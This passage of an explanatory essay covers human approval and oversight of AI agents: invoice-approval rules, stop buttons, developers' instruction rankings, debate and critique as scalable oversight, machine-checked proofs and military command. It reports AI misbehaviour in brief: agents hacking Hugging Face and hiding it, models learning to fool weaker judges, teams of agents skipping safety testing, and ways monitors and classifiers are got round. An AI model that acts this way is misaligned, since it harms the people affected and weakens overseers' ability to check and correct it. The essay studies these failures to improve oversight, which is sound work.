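| Pay more than €25,000 | Finance director | Managing director | No payment |
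| Pay a new or changed bank account, whatever the sum | Accountant, after phoning the supplier | Payroll manager | No payment |
| Reject a self-employed person's invoice | Purchasing manager | Finance director | No rejection; the request goes to the deputy after two working days |
| Change the agent's limits or switch off its fraud check | Finance director and managing director together | A board member, for either | No change |
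| Stop the agent | Anyone in the finance team | None needed | The agent keeps running |
| Restart the agent | Finance director | Managing director | The agent stays off |

The company records a named person for each role and the dates when the deputy covers. A shared mailbox works less well because three people can read the same request and each leave it to the other two. The deputy needs the same information and the same right to refuse as the accountant, and takes over at a set time rather than when somebody notices the accountant is ill.

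In every reserved line, the agent must treat silence as a refusal, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This protects the company but not the freelance translator. If nobody answers a proposal to reject the translator's invoice, the agent sends no rejection, but the translator still isn't paid. Wherever waiting does harm, the request therefore needs a deadline after which it moves to the deputy. The agent must never treat a missed deadline as permission to act.

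The approver also records a specific reason, to avoid the empty log-keeping that Bainbridge warned about. "Rang the supplier on the number in the 2024 contract; she confirmed the new account" describes a check that did not rely on the agent's summary, whereas "Looks fine" is useless to anyone who reads it later. Reasons for refusals are also worth keeping, because the company can follow them up and learn how often its accountant holds up a genuine invoice.

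Cheng and Cheng recommend keeping approval rules in one shared component instead of writing them into each application. Otherwise, the invoice software might require approval at €3,700 and the travel-expenses agent at €10,000 without anyone noticing. The drawback, which a careful company can manage, is that anyone who can edit the shared component can give themselves any authority they like. Changing the agent's limits therefore has its own line in the table and needs two people.

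### Stopping the system mid-task

Each approval covers one action, but an agent working through 300 invoices can start to go wrong at the fortieth. Someone then has to halt the whole run.

The table lets anyone in the finance team stop the agent, but only the finance director can restart it. A mistaken stop usually delays payments by a few hours, while a mistaken restart may cost a lot of money. A junior clerk who needed permission to stop the agent would probably hesitate for too long. The stop covers only payments, so nobody can use it to switch off the fraud check.

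How a stop button works matters more than who controls it. The button should first cut off the agent's access to the payment tool, because that works whatever the model does, while typing "stop" to the agent works only if the model obeys. It should also hold any payments waiting in the queue for the bank.

Stopping the agent halfway through a task can cause it to pay an invoice twice. If it stops after sending a payment but before entering it in the ledger, it will find the invoice still marked unpaid when the finance director restarts it, and pay again. To prevent this, the software can log each payment before sending it, with a unique reference that reveals a second attempt, and the accountant can compare the ledger with the bank statement before the restart.

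The company should test the button on an ordinary working day and count how many payments still go out. Until then, it won't know whether the clerk, who has formal authority to stop the agent, can actually do so.

### An AI that asks first

In the arrangement above, people decide beforehand what the agent must ask about. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that developers design the AI itself to ask. He worried that even if AI systems do what people intend, they might come to outperform people at nearly every job, and that there would be strong economic reasons to let them run companies, and perhaps armies and governments too. Others have suggested pausing development or avoiding the riskier kinds of training. Schulman offered his idea as another option, which he called "deeply flawed in its own ways".

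Under the proposal he calls a leash, the AI must ask a human for approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. He admits the word is slightly wrong, because the model would hold its own leash. The person must understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI may first have to teach them the background and perhaps quiz them to check that they have understood.

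Suppose the invoice agent proposes paying €60,000 now for a year's supply of office furniture to get a 5 per cent discount. It asks the finance director what the company would get back if the supplier went bankrupt after six months. The director answers €30,000, for the half not yet delivered. The agent explains that the company would have to claim alongside the other creditors and might get almost nothing. A director who understands this may still accept the discount, but will know what the company is risking to save €3,000.

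The proposal could catch unusual decisions that nobody thought to list in the table. But like any prompt that relies on the model's judgement, it fails if the model doesn't identify a decision as consequential, so a company would be wise to keep the table as well.

A further difficulty, which Schulman did not raise, is that the agent seeking approval also writes the lesson and marks the quiz. If its account leaves out the supplier's debts, the director can get full marks and still be badly informed. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier for much the same reason. Someone else could set the questions, but helping people judge work they could not check unaided is itself a research problem, known as scalable oversight.

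Schulman thought the idea was challenging but feasible with existing alignment methods, and that it would be useful immediately. An assistant that asks before it spends money or sends a password to another site gives its user some protection against phishing.

He conceded that there would be a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down. Experience with permission prompts supports his concern, and a lesson with a quiz takes far longer than a click. The pressure would be easier to resist if the AI asked for this kind of approval only a few times a week.

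Schulman considered lobbying the most serious flaw. Once regulators decide what an AI must ask about, workers in every occupation have a reason to push for their own tasks to be on the list. His example was the New York subway, where he said trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for it. Rules like that could protect jobs without making anyone safer, and society would lose many of the benefits of AI.

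Evidence can separate the two kinds of rule in some cases. If a law required an accountant to approve every €100 invoice, the break-even calculation would count against it. Other rules are harder to classify. A rule that only a judge may send someone to prison rests partly on accountability, which catch rates don't measure. A union that wants to keep its members' jobs may also be right about a danger. Lawmakers could at least let each such rule expire after a few years unless someone makes the case for it again.

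### Whose instructions the model puts first

Before a company adds its own table, an agent's developer has already trained the agent to rank the instructions it receives. OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in a constitution for its Claude models, published in its current form in January 2026. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is newer. It is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and Microsoft opened it for six weeks of public comment on 14 September.

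The table gives the order in the late-2025 versions of the Model Spec, the January constitution and the September draft. "Operators" and "developers" are the businesses that build products on a model, and "users" are the people who talk to it.

| Text | Who outranks whom | When instructions conflict | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's root and system rules, then developers, users and default guidelines | The higher level wins | The model may not make avoiding shutdown a goal, and independent work needs a condition for stopping |
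| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, then operators, then users, though not strictly | Operators usually prevail over users, but may not turn the model against users' basic interests | The model may object and decline to take part, but may not resist through deception, sabotage or escape |
| Microsoft's draft code | The code, then operators' policies, then users' preferences | The code wins, even if the model must fail at its task | The model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown |

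Developers rank above users, but they don't decide everything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to "roast" them, or mock them for fun. The model should generally do so, because its policy against abuse is a default that users can set aside. A request for help with making a bomb is covered by a hard rule that neither users nor developers can change.

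Microsoft's draft is the most specific about agents. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, after which the model needs new authorisation to continue or restart. Models must not hide their actions from human auditors. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, linked the need for such control to a July incident. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done.

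All three companies want their models to accept being stopped. Anthropic leaves the most room for the model's own judgement about what to help with, as long as it refuses openly. That fits the earlier conclusion that a right to stop an AI system is easier to justify than a right to command it. When Anthropic and the businesses or people using Claude disagree about safety, the constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say. The company justifies this by its legal responsibility for the model, not by a claim to greater wisdom.

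These rankings leave a large gap for a company with an invoice agent because they sort people by their relation to the product. The accountant and the finance director may both be simply "users". If a trainee types that the finance director has approved a payment, the agent's only evidence is a user's claim. The approval therefore has to reach the payment tool from the director's own account.

The rankings are more helpful against forged instructions. In Microsoft's draft, as Hennis describes it, files, web pages, tool results and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "untrusted text" at the bottom of OpenAI's early 2025 ranking. An agent following these rankings would treat an email that says "our bank details have changed, please pay today" as information to assess, not as an instruction.

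These texts describe intended behaviour, which a model may not follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes itself as just one component of the company's safety strategy. Microsoft doesn't yet train its models on the draft, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence about the product, not as a control.

The developer can also change the rules or the model. Wei and Shu point out that a supplier can shape its customers' decisions without formal command over them, by updating a model, changing what it refuses or withdrawing it. A new version might be less likely to flag a changed bank account. If the company keeps the €3,700 limit and the list of approvers in its own payment software, a model update won't change them.

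### When each checker relies on the others

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and staged what sounded like one of them having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. This is usually called diffusion of responsibility.

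*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in teams of AI agents. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because at the stated prices, treating 27 of the 28 septic patients in the test set, and nobody else, would cost $1,445 per patient.

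The teams gave up far more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was around 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But more capable models are not always worse in teams. In a task that involved recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

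The transcripts from the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix the problem. An agent that had written its own module correctly could treat the rest as someone else's job.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. The next table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team and adjusted for differences between the models. The last column shows how much of the gain remained after also adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

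| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain left after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both the lead and the specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed it to change any file, including the other coders' work. Most of the benefit of having a lead disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by getting someone to test and repair the program. The written specification seems instead to have made each coder more cautious about its own module.

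Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did telling coders to report concerns to the manager. Reviews by other agents were also ineffective, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat, but not reliably. Everyone in the chat could mention a problem, but nobody had the job of looking for one. The lead had that job, and could fix the problems it found without asking the coder who wrote the code.

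A lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models on the sepsis task and helped inconsistently with the news recommender. Adding the specification made the results more reliable, though teams of Opus 4.6 agents still fell 8 points short on the news task. The link between the agents' behaviour and the safety gap was also weaker on that task. All the models came from one developer. The lead was an AI agent, so the experiment did not test what happens when a company names a person. Darley and Latané's result gives some reason to expect that people would respond the same way.

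Groups of people and software can have the same problem. Claude Code's classifier let some dangerous actions through because it wrongly treated them as approved by the user, and a user might just as easily approve a command assuming the classifier has checked it. With an invoice, the agent compares the documents, the fraud software looks for odd patterns, the accountant approves and the bank runs its own checks. All four could let a forged change of bank account through if each relies on another to confirm it. In the table, the accountant is responsible for the phone call, which avoids this.

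### More decisions than people

Sorting decisions into categories, as this table does, gives a large one-time cut in the work people have to do, but the remaining work still grows with the business. The table may therefore suit a small office but break down when agents make thousands of decisions an hour. Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a week. The agent pays 340 of them alone, the accountant spends three minutes on each of 45 larger ones and ten minutes on each of 12 that involve new or changed accounts, and the finance director decides the other three. The accountant's share takes four and a quarter hours, compared with 20 hours for spending three minutes on every invoice. If the business grows tenfold, that share takes more than 42 hours, which is a full-time job.

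Delegation by category solves part of the problem. People can decide on a whole class of actions in advance, as the commander of an Aegis ship does, and many small payments are similar enough for one careful decision to cover them. It also keeps someone accountable, because the finance director who set the €3,700 limit is responsible for what the agent does below it.

But an error in a rule affects every case the rule covers. An accountant who misjudges one small invoice loses the company at most €3,700, while an agent following a wrong rule can repeat the mistake 340 times a week. Checking a sample afterwards helps mainly with common faults. If 1 per cent of the agent's payments are bad and the accountant examines 20 a week, the chance of seeing at least one bad payment within ten weeks is about 87 per cent. If only 1 in 1,000 is bad, the chance is about 18 per cent. In both cases, the accountant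 still has to recognise the bad payment.

People may also try to work around the categories. A forger who learns of the limit can send several invoices for €3,600, which is why the table has a monthly cap for each supplier. A forger with ten fake suppliers already on the books can get round that cap too. Some cases belong to no category until something has gone wrong. Sending all unfamiliar cases to a person works only if the software can recognize them as unfamiliar.

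Cheng and Cheng suggest adjusting the categories over time. In their design, repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that the system can safely automate them, while frequent overrides may call for tighter limits. Tightening limits after frequent overrides is sound, but relying on repeated approvals has the weakness that Salerno and colleagues identified, because a tired accountant approves everything. Testing the accountant with fake invoices would give the company a better reason to widen the agent's authority than a long run of approvals.

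Growth creates pressure to raise the thresholds for human review. When the accountant runs out of hours, the company can hire another, pay some invoices late or raise the limit. Raising it may well be right if the agent has improved or fraud has become rarer. But if the finance director raises it only because the queue is too long, and nobody estimates how much the company will lose on unchecked payments, the decision is expedient even though the right person made it.

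## Approving work that the reviewer could not do

The accountant in these examples could check the work but lacks the time. With ten minutes and a telephone, they can find out whether the company owes €4,800 for chairs. As AI systems outperform their overseers, people will have to approve more work that they could not have done themselves. Suppose the company's agent proposes replacing its forty suppliers with three, on five-year contracts, and supports this with a forecast that nobody in the company can follow. The finance director can still consent by signing, but the signature does not show that they understood the plan.

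Reviewers may not notice that they are in this position. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised a web-browsing agent on tasks that anyone could do by hand. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and the participants and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In a food-ordering task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket held two.

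The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how hard the work is to check, which can be very different from how hard it is to do. Some work is extremely difficult to do but easy to check, some can be checked if the reviewer has help, and some cannot yet be checked by anyone before the decision is due.

### Hard to find, easy to check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. Checking it took one day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on 21 November.

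This was possible because the proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean proof breaks an argument into very small steps. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. This check doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

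The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026 and some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though he had not seen an agent try this unasked. The community therefore ran the Riemann proof through several independent checkers. One of them, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

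*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the checker con-leche and the proof of its soundness under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche approved the Riemann proof, which was also found with Claude. Readers don't have to rely on Claude to check its own work, because Lean's official kernel checked the soundness proof and also accepted the Riemann proof directly.

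The machine check cannot settle whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and no proof of it would pass. A more dangerous mistake would be to accidentally add a condition that no numbers meet, because the statement would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of something worthless.

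People could check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis well because it is a few lines long and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. People had to make sure the statement and its definitions were right, but they could leave checking the 17 million lines of proof to the machine.

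Work that the reviewer could not do is not always easy to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully. Xena also reports that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 theorems in October, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

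A proof can also be checked well before people understand it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an independent check that finished without errors on 21 November. A day later, his guide to the proof for human readers had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. A mathematician can therefore be sure that the theorem is true while having little idea why. The mathematician still understands the claim and has good reason to rely on the check, so it would be misleading to call this consent without understanding.

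Little office work is like this. Software can confirm that the supplier plan meets every delivery date and stays within budget, however the agent came up with it. But the plan could meet every written condition and still leave the company dependent on a firm that is about to go bankrupt. The director has the same problem as whoever wrote the faulty Fermat statement, but has no library of carefully vetted conditions to borrow from.

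### Critics, debates and smaller questions

**Scalable oversight** is the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not produce or check unaided. Most of these methods add a second AI or change what the person has to judge, and Schulman's quiz does neither.

The simplest method is critique, in which one AI drafts the supplier contract and another points out its faults. The critic might report that clause 14 lets the supplier raise prices without limit after the first year. The director could easily have missed this in ninety pages, but can read clause 14 and check whether the critic is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also invented problems.

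*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI fact-checker with human raters on 1,918 sentences from an AI's answers. The fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate in 87.7 per cent of cases, and a majority vote of the raters did so in 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 per cent. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

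Jain and colleagues then gave raters different kinds of help with the doubtful sentences. When raters saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, they followed it too often when it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right (79.3 per cent against 71.3 without help) and no worse where it was wrong. Combining the AI with a majority vote of these raters was 91.3 per cent accurate and made over a quarter fewer errors than the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

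Debate goes further by making two AIs argue against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. It works roughly like this:

1. One AI defends an answer, and an equally capable one attacks it.
2. They take turns, and each can respond to what the other has said.
3. A judge who knows less than either decides who was right.
4. In training, the winner gets the reward.

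The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. If one AI tells the director that the new supplier is financially sound, the other can point to a loan due in March. The argument then depends on one line in the supplier's accounts, which the director can look up. Irving and colleagues also made an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time can directly check only answers that come with a short proof, but could settle a much larger class of questions with the help of two perfect debaters.

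"AI Safety via Debate" describes a simple first experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels. Later tests with people and texts gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read something the judge could not, and to help less when everyone had the same information.

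*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent tests with human judges, involving 507 participants across five arrangements. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half held a mistaken view of the subject beforehand. In the basic arrangement, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and chose again.

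Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy among people who instead questioned a single AI that argued for one side fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate result is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is not far above what guessing would achieve. The debate group also started lower, and with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Combining the votes of several people, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

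Other studies give reasons for caution. In the fact-checking experiments, raters given a one-turn debate did no better than unaided raters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people answer hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right three-quarters of the time. Reading arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

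The remaining method is to split a task into parts that a person can assess. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. An AI broke each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them all. People then answered the parts where the AI's confidence was below 80 per cent, and it combined everything into a final answer.

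On the questions that the AI found hardest, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for long texts and by 10 points for factual searches. It lowered accuracy by about 42 points on graduate-level science, though that figure comes from at most fifteen questions. It made no difference to detecting deception, because the AI divided up the wrong thing. Given a conversation about gardening in which another AI might have been acting suspiciously, it wrote questions about gardening and none about the other AI's behaviour.

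Across all 952 test questions, adding people raised the score from 68.9 per cent for the AI alone to at most 69.3 per cent, whichever kind of help the people had. The participants were not experts, and experts might have added more. But there was little room for improvement, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9 per cent of questions.

### Using AI to judge AI

One objection to all these methods is that a reviewer who cannot judge one AI now depends on another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed reasons to worry about this. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but most of its reasons apply more widely. Models that share training data and methods may make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Some mistakes may also be so unlike human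 ones that reviewers would not think to look for them.

Shared mistakes can make a second checker almost useless. If two independent checkers each miss 10 per cent of serious flaws, together they miss 1 per cent. But if the second is so similar to the first that it misses 80 per cent of the flaws the first missed, together they miss 8 per cent. The director who sees two approvals will probably assume the figure is nearer 1 per cent.

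The best reply is that the reviewer doesn't have to trust the second AI, only to check what it points out, as a director can by reading clause 14. Elasky and colleagues found that checking claims rather than trusting them mattered even when the judge was a weaker AI. They tried debate with five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and it helped in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after seeing a critique. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds added almost nothing.

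Setting AIs against each other may also help in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opposing critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its scores rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

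However, the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited each criticism to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this sort of exploitation by default.

The reply is therefore convincing when an argument comes down to something the person can look up, such as a clause, a quotation or a line in the accounts, but much weaker when every part of the problem is a matter of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, have no good way of allowing for shared assumptions. They give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten rest on one doubtful assumption, the papers are worth far less than ten separate pieces of evidence.

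### Practical aids for the reviewer

Even with a good critic, somebody has to stay alert and know the subject. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to support that person, drawing on older research on automation. They did not test any of the proposals themselves, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

**Judging first** means that the reviewer records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar devices reduced over-reliance on AI, although people most disliked the designs that worked best. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not improve accuracy overall. It is also little use to a director who does not know how to forecast supply costs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking a reviewer what evidence would change their mind, which the director could probably answer.

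In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a related display for finished tasks, which showed what the user had asked for and what the agent had assumed. Twelve participants found errors faster with it (Hedges' g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). The study was tiny, but it suggests that a clearer display can raise reviewers' confidence in approving work without making approval safer.

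A company can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in their work, such as fake invoices for an accountant to catch. Airports have long added images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags for the same purpose. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown that people miss rare targets, found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could turn against the reviewer. A company can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

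Under rotation, reviewers switch between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Norman Mackworth found in his wartime experiments that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in attention. This is good evidence for breaks, but it doesn't show that a rested person can judge a forecast they don't understand.

**Practice without AI.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves. Jain and colleagues' raters, working without AI help both times, improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent between the first and last rounds as the group gained experience. By then, the quotations that had once helped them made no difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence worsened their performance. This was not a controlled trial of practice, and the improvement may partly reflect less able raters dropping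 out.

What people practise probably matters as well. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly sound even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. An accountant who types in invoices by hand once a month might be practising the wrong skill. Investigating a few suspicious invoices from start to finish would be better practice.

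### When nobody can check in time

Sometimes none of this is enough. Bowkis and colleagues' main example is the judgement that a new AI model is safe to use. If researchers read too much into their tests, they may discover the mistake only after releasing the model. In the milder case of the supplier plan, the forecast covers five years but the old contracts expire on Friday.

The director can simply refuse. Otherwise there are four reasonable choices, and a company can combine them.

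| Choice | What the company does | What someone must still judge | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Extends the old contracts by six months | Whether the forecast will be easier to check by then | Waiting does serious harm, or makes nothing clearer |
| Limit the action | Moves one product line to a new supplier, with a spending cap | The most the company could lose | The problem appears only at full scale |
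| Make it reversible | Negotiates the right to leave after a year and keeps ordering from some old suppliers | How anyone would notice that the plan was going wrong | The damage is slow, or the old suppliers close |
| Delegate openly | Lets the agent decide and records that nobody has verified the forecast | How well the agent has done on similar forecasts | There are no similar forecasts |

If the action is limited, the director may still be unable to tell whether the forecast is right, but they can understand that the company will lose no more than €50,000 if it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent asking for approval could offer several options instead of one recommendation, so the director might choose between a small trial and a larger one. The limit must also cover indirect losses, such as the company's biggest customer cancelling an order because one part arrived late.

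Delegating openly is often better than getting a signature from someone who has not understood the work. In the fact-checking system, for example, the AI's verdict stood on 1,638 sentences, people decided the other 280, and nobody claimed to have reviewed them all. Tests had shown how often the AI and the people together would be wrong. A company that delegates its forecasts should likewise record who chose to do so, on what evidence, and when they will review the decision. The director is then accountable for choosing to rely on the agent, a choice they can understand and defend.

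This works only if someone can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, so it could not have been used to choose which cases to pass to a person. For work like that, a company has no basis for open delegation and should delay the action or keep it small enough that a mistake would be tolerable.

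## Human command over the use of force

The idea of command authority comes from armed forces, which have to make urgent decisions about life and death. A warship's captain who sees an unidentified aircraft approaching may have less than four minutes to act, and the crew could die if the captain does nothing. By contrast, a finance director who cannot check a supplier plan by Friday can refuse it or try it on one product line. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian military doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders.

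A colonel can let a sergeant choose the route and the moment to open fire and still be in command. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons is over whether this remains true when the subordinate is a machine.

### What the American directive requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though it is often read that way, and it does not ban weapons that select their own targets. A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon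 that then fires by itself.

The directive sets stricter rules for testing and approving a weapon than for using it. Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, the Department must test it again. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces use it, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks.

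The Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 text as current policy in March 2026. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). But the same month, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In July, Tan argued for updating the Department's definitions (2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). By December, officials had deadlines for planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed that autumn (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

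### Vincennes, Patriot and Petrov

Armed forces have decades of experience with people who must decide quickly on a machine's evidence. Three of these four incidents ended in deaths.

| Incident | What the machine showed | Who held authority | Time to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, July 1988 | An aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code | The ship's captain | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | The ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people |
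| Patriot battery and a British Tornado, March 2003 | An incoming anti-radar missile | The battery's crew | About one minute | Both airmen died |
| Patriot battery and a US Navy Hornet, April 2003 | An incoming ballistic missile that did not exist | The officer who ordered the launchers to be ready | Almost none after that order | The pilot died |
| Soviet early-warning centre, September 1983 | Five incoming American missiles | The Soviet leaders, who relied on the duty officer's report | About five minutes for the duty officer, by his account | He reported a false alarm, correctly |

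The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles to defend a ship. Its recorded data were correct and showed Iran Air flight 655 climbing after take-off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. But crew members told Captain William Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, gaining speed, and had sent a code associated with an F-14 fighter. The US Navy's investigation concluded that the operator had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft at the airport.

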